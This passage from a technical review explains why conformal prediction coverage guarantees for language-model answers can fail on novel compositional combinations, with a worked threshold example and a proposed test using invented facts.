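Damani and colleagues tried something similar with one model. They had it write several analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidences. The Brier score improved only modestly because the analyses mostly agreed. The test covered HotpotQA and the six other sets together, so it mainly concerns general shift.

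### Why conformal coverage can fail

Conformal prediction produces a set of answers instead of a confidence, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. A common version works as follows:

1. Take $n$ calibration questions with known answers. For each, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so a high score means that the model did badly.
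2. Choose an acceptable failure rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new question, include every answer whose score, calculated in the same way, is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration questions and a failure rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.6, the set for a new question contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.4.

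The guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to come in any order. The new question's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 scores. It has at least a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, and if it does, the set contains the right answer. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

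Familiar questions and new combinations aren't exchangeable. If all 99 calibration questions are familiar and the next question requires a new combination, the model will tend to give the right answer a lower probability, so that question's score is more likely to be among the highest. If the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.4 on only 35% of new combinations, the sets will contain the right answer 35% of the time instead of 90%. The sets may also be misleadingly small. For example, if the model gives "Denmark" 0.8 and "Copenhagen" 0.1, the set contains only "Denmark".

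Mixing new combinations into the calibration data restores the guarantee for the mixture as a whole, but not for familiar and new combinations separately. For example, if 90% of questions use familiar combinations and their prediction sets contain the right answer 96% of the time, the overall rate is 90% even if the rate for new combinations is only 36%.

Calibrating separately on new combinations would help if one could recognize them and had enough correct answers to check the model's answers against. The combinations used for calibration would also have to be exchangeable with later ones. For example, COGS has 21 kinds of difference between its training and test sets, and a threshold set using 20 of them might fail on the last, particularly if the last involves deeper nesting and the others involve words in new roles.

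A weighted version of the method gives more weight to calibration questions of a kind that is more common in the test. This can correct for some differences between the two sets, but only if every kind of test question had some chance of appearing in the calibration data, so it can't correct for combinations that were deliberately excluded.

### What the closest tests leave open

Most results on presumed-new combinations come from multi-hop questions. These include the HotpotQA results of Damani and colleagues and of Zhang, Peng and colleagues. Guo and colleagues trained a model in a way that greatly reduced calibration error on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, but the training probably used similar questions.

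Somov and Tutubalina tried a simpler remedy, adjusting the scores with part of the test data, but it did not make any model well calibrated on query structures that were absent from fine-tuning. A system can also act on low confidence without correcting it. Lin and colleagues did this by handing uncertain parts of a graph to a rule-based parser, but their evidence concerns general distribution shift rather than new combinations specifically.

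Researchers could test these methods on held-out combinations by teaching a model invented facts, then running RLCR or CALIBER on two-step questions that chain together only some of them. The test would include new pairings of facts that had appeared in chains and pairings of facts that the model had only seen alone. If confidence stayed calibrated on the first group but not the second, the training would have taught the model to recognize a familiar kind of chain. The test would also need single-fact questions of equal difficulty for comparison.
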